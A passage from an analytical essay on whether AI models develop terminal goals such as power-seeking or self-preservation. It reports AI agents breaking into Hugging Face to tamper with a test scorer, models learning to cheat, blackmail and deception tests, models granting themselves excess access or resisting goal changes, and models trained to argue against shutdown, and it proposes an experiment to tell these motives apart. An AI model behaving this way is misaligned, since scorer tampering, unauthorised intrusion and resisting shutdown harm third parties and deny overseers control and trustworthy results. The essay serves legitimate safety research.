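This supports part of the training reading, since rewarding one kind of behavior changed how the model acted in very different situations. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, and most of the other misbehavior did not appear. If rewards had just turned cheating into a goal, one sentence of permission should not have made so much difference. A better explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that someone who cheats against the rules is likely to be dishonest in other ways, and training it to cheat pushed it toward that sort of character. The experiment therefore involves both pursuit of a high score and imitation, and gives only weak support to the idea that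 training made power a terminal goal.

A much larger case, which was not part of an experiment on motives, occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack seemed primarily aimed at understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked. In Greenblatt's shorter account of the same title (2026), the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn enough about the scorer to trick or tamper with it. Others hoped to find answers to particular tasks, or to obtain access and equipment that the agents could share.

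Many of these agents had received tasks that they could not complete honestly. Knowledge of the scorer was useful for getting a passing grade, so for most of them it still served a purpose. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, and they put a great deal of work into getting around this nonexistent check. Like the people who overvalued points in Hsee's experiments, they were wrong about what would help, which is different from continuing to want something after learning that it is useless.

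Agents that had little chance of passing came closest to pursuing a means after it had stopped serving its purpose. Wijk and colleagues found that some of them risked ruining their own results to learn about the scorer for the others. They no longer had much reason to study it for their own score, but the knowledge still helped other agents, and Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination among the agents to help their peers. A simple test would be to tell such agents, truthfully and convincingly, that the scorer ignores how they got their answers and that every agent already knows this. If they kept studying the scorer, we would have some reason to think that knowledge of it had become an end in itself.

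Some agents in the incident also ended their own runs to gather information, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. The incident shows how much harm agents can do in pursuit of a score without wanting control over anyone. But the evidence about their motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them.

### System cards and ordinary work

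Developers report some of their tests in system cards, documents that describe a new model's behavior and risks. These cards can be misleading when they leave out how a test was set up. According to Quanta Magazine, the GPT-4 system card described how the model had hired a person to solve a visual puzzle and pretended to have poor eyesight. The card didn't mention that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and helped it when it lost track.

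Anthropic has tested its models more systematically. It used short questions and long automated conversations to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 for scheming, deception and attempts to exploit flaws in a task. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.5, it had also reduced that model's rate of misbehavior in the blackmail scenario and similar tests to zero. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic has applied the same training methods to every production model since.

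A zero in such a test is hard to interpret by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a blackmail rate near zero, but Anthropic had trained it on invented scenarios much like the test. In situations far from those, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the later Claude 4.6 models. Training had suppressed the behavior in familiar settings without removing its cause in others. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out other scenarios in which Opus 4.5 would act harmfully on its own.

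Tests can also suggest to a model the motive they are meant to detect. Gerson and Aditya describe one, inspired by the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, in which a model has to report on every file in a folder. One file contains a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, warning that developers will retrain the model if it reports certain files and telling it to leave them out. A model that omits those files may want to avoid retraining, but it may also just be following the note, which supplies both the action and a reason for it.

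Ordinary work provides a better test for a terminal goal, because someone who wants power for its own sake should take it when it is easy to get. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven leading models on 2,800 Linux maintenance tasks, such as setting up secure logins or finding a program that was using too much processing power. A model could always complete the task with limited permissions, but it could also give itself more access than it needed. In some versions, the researchers threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. Other AI models judged the results, and the researchers used human ratings to correct for their errors.

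The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent, depending on the model. The judges could recognize power-seeking, since they detected it every time the researchers instructed models to seek power. The low rates are therefore fairly strong evidence against a terminal goal that shows up whenever a model has the opportunity. They also fit the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's objection to Hinton's argument, made in Quanta Magazine, that a person asked to fetch coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources.

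However, the low rates depend partly on what counts as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues found that models more often exploited flaws in the tests and resisted changes to their goals, but they classified both separately from power-seeking. Many accounts of instrumental convergence include resisting such changes, because an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve its present ones. The tasks were also short, at most 25 steps each, so models seldom had long to benefit from extra access, which would be more useful to an agent running a company for a year.

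### Isolating a terminal goal

Developers can train a model to act as if its survival mattered. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on conversations in which they argued against being shut down or replaced, then testing them in 36 new scenarios. In one scenario, the model clearly argued for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive anyone, and a judge scored its response 8 out of 10 for self-preservation. The training examples demonstrated this behavior directly, so it did not grow out of something useful.

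In that experiment's examples, models pointed to unfinished work, lost information about the user and broken working relationships, all practical reasons for keeping a system running. A model can thus learn to defend its survival as an end while giving only reasons that treat it as a means. Conversely, a model that resists shutdown to finish a task can write about fearing death because people do. We therefore can't identify a terminal goal from a model's explanations alone.

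Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine, doubts that language models have a drive for power. He argues that a machine would have to maintain itself, as a living body does, before it could care about survival, and that nothing a language model writes affects whether it continues to exist. He may be right about caring in that sense. But the agents in the maze kept collecting keys although their existence did not depend on them, so training can make a system without such a body behave as if it had a terminal goal.

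An experiment to isolate this would have to hold the text constant while changing what training rewards. Researchers could start from one pretrained model, preferably one trained on little text about AI, as in Tice and colleagues' study, and train two copies of it on the same long tasks. The first copy would earn more reward when it obtained extra computing time, while the second would always have a fixed amount of computing time. Because both copies had been trained on the same text, imitation alone could not explain a difference between them.

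After training, the researchers would offer both copies extra computing time once a task was complete, tell them that they did not need it, and subtract points for taking it. Neither the task nor the score would then give the copies a reason to accept. To check for habit, the researchers would make each copy obtain the time by a method it had never used for that purpose. If the first copy took the time in 30 percent of trials and the second in 5 percent, the difference would be good evidence that training had turned a means into an end. The researchers could then continue training with the penalty in place and measure how long the preference lasted.

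They would also need a model known to have the goal, to check that the test could detect it. They could train one by directly rewarding it for gathering computing time it never used. If the test missed the goal in that model, finding nothing in the others would be only weak evidence that they lacked it.

I would begin with computing time because survival is harder to define for a language model. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines what a model's "I" refers to, which might be the character it plays or the program that can play many characters. If a model tries to save its current conversation but doesn't object to its developers deleting its parameters, it is unclear whether this counts as self-preservation. The paper also mentions an experiment in which models trained to claim consciousness expressed new preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring. A model's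 attitude toward its survival may therefore depend on what its training has led it to say about itself, even when nobody has rewarded it for staying on.
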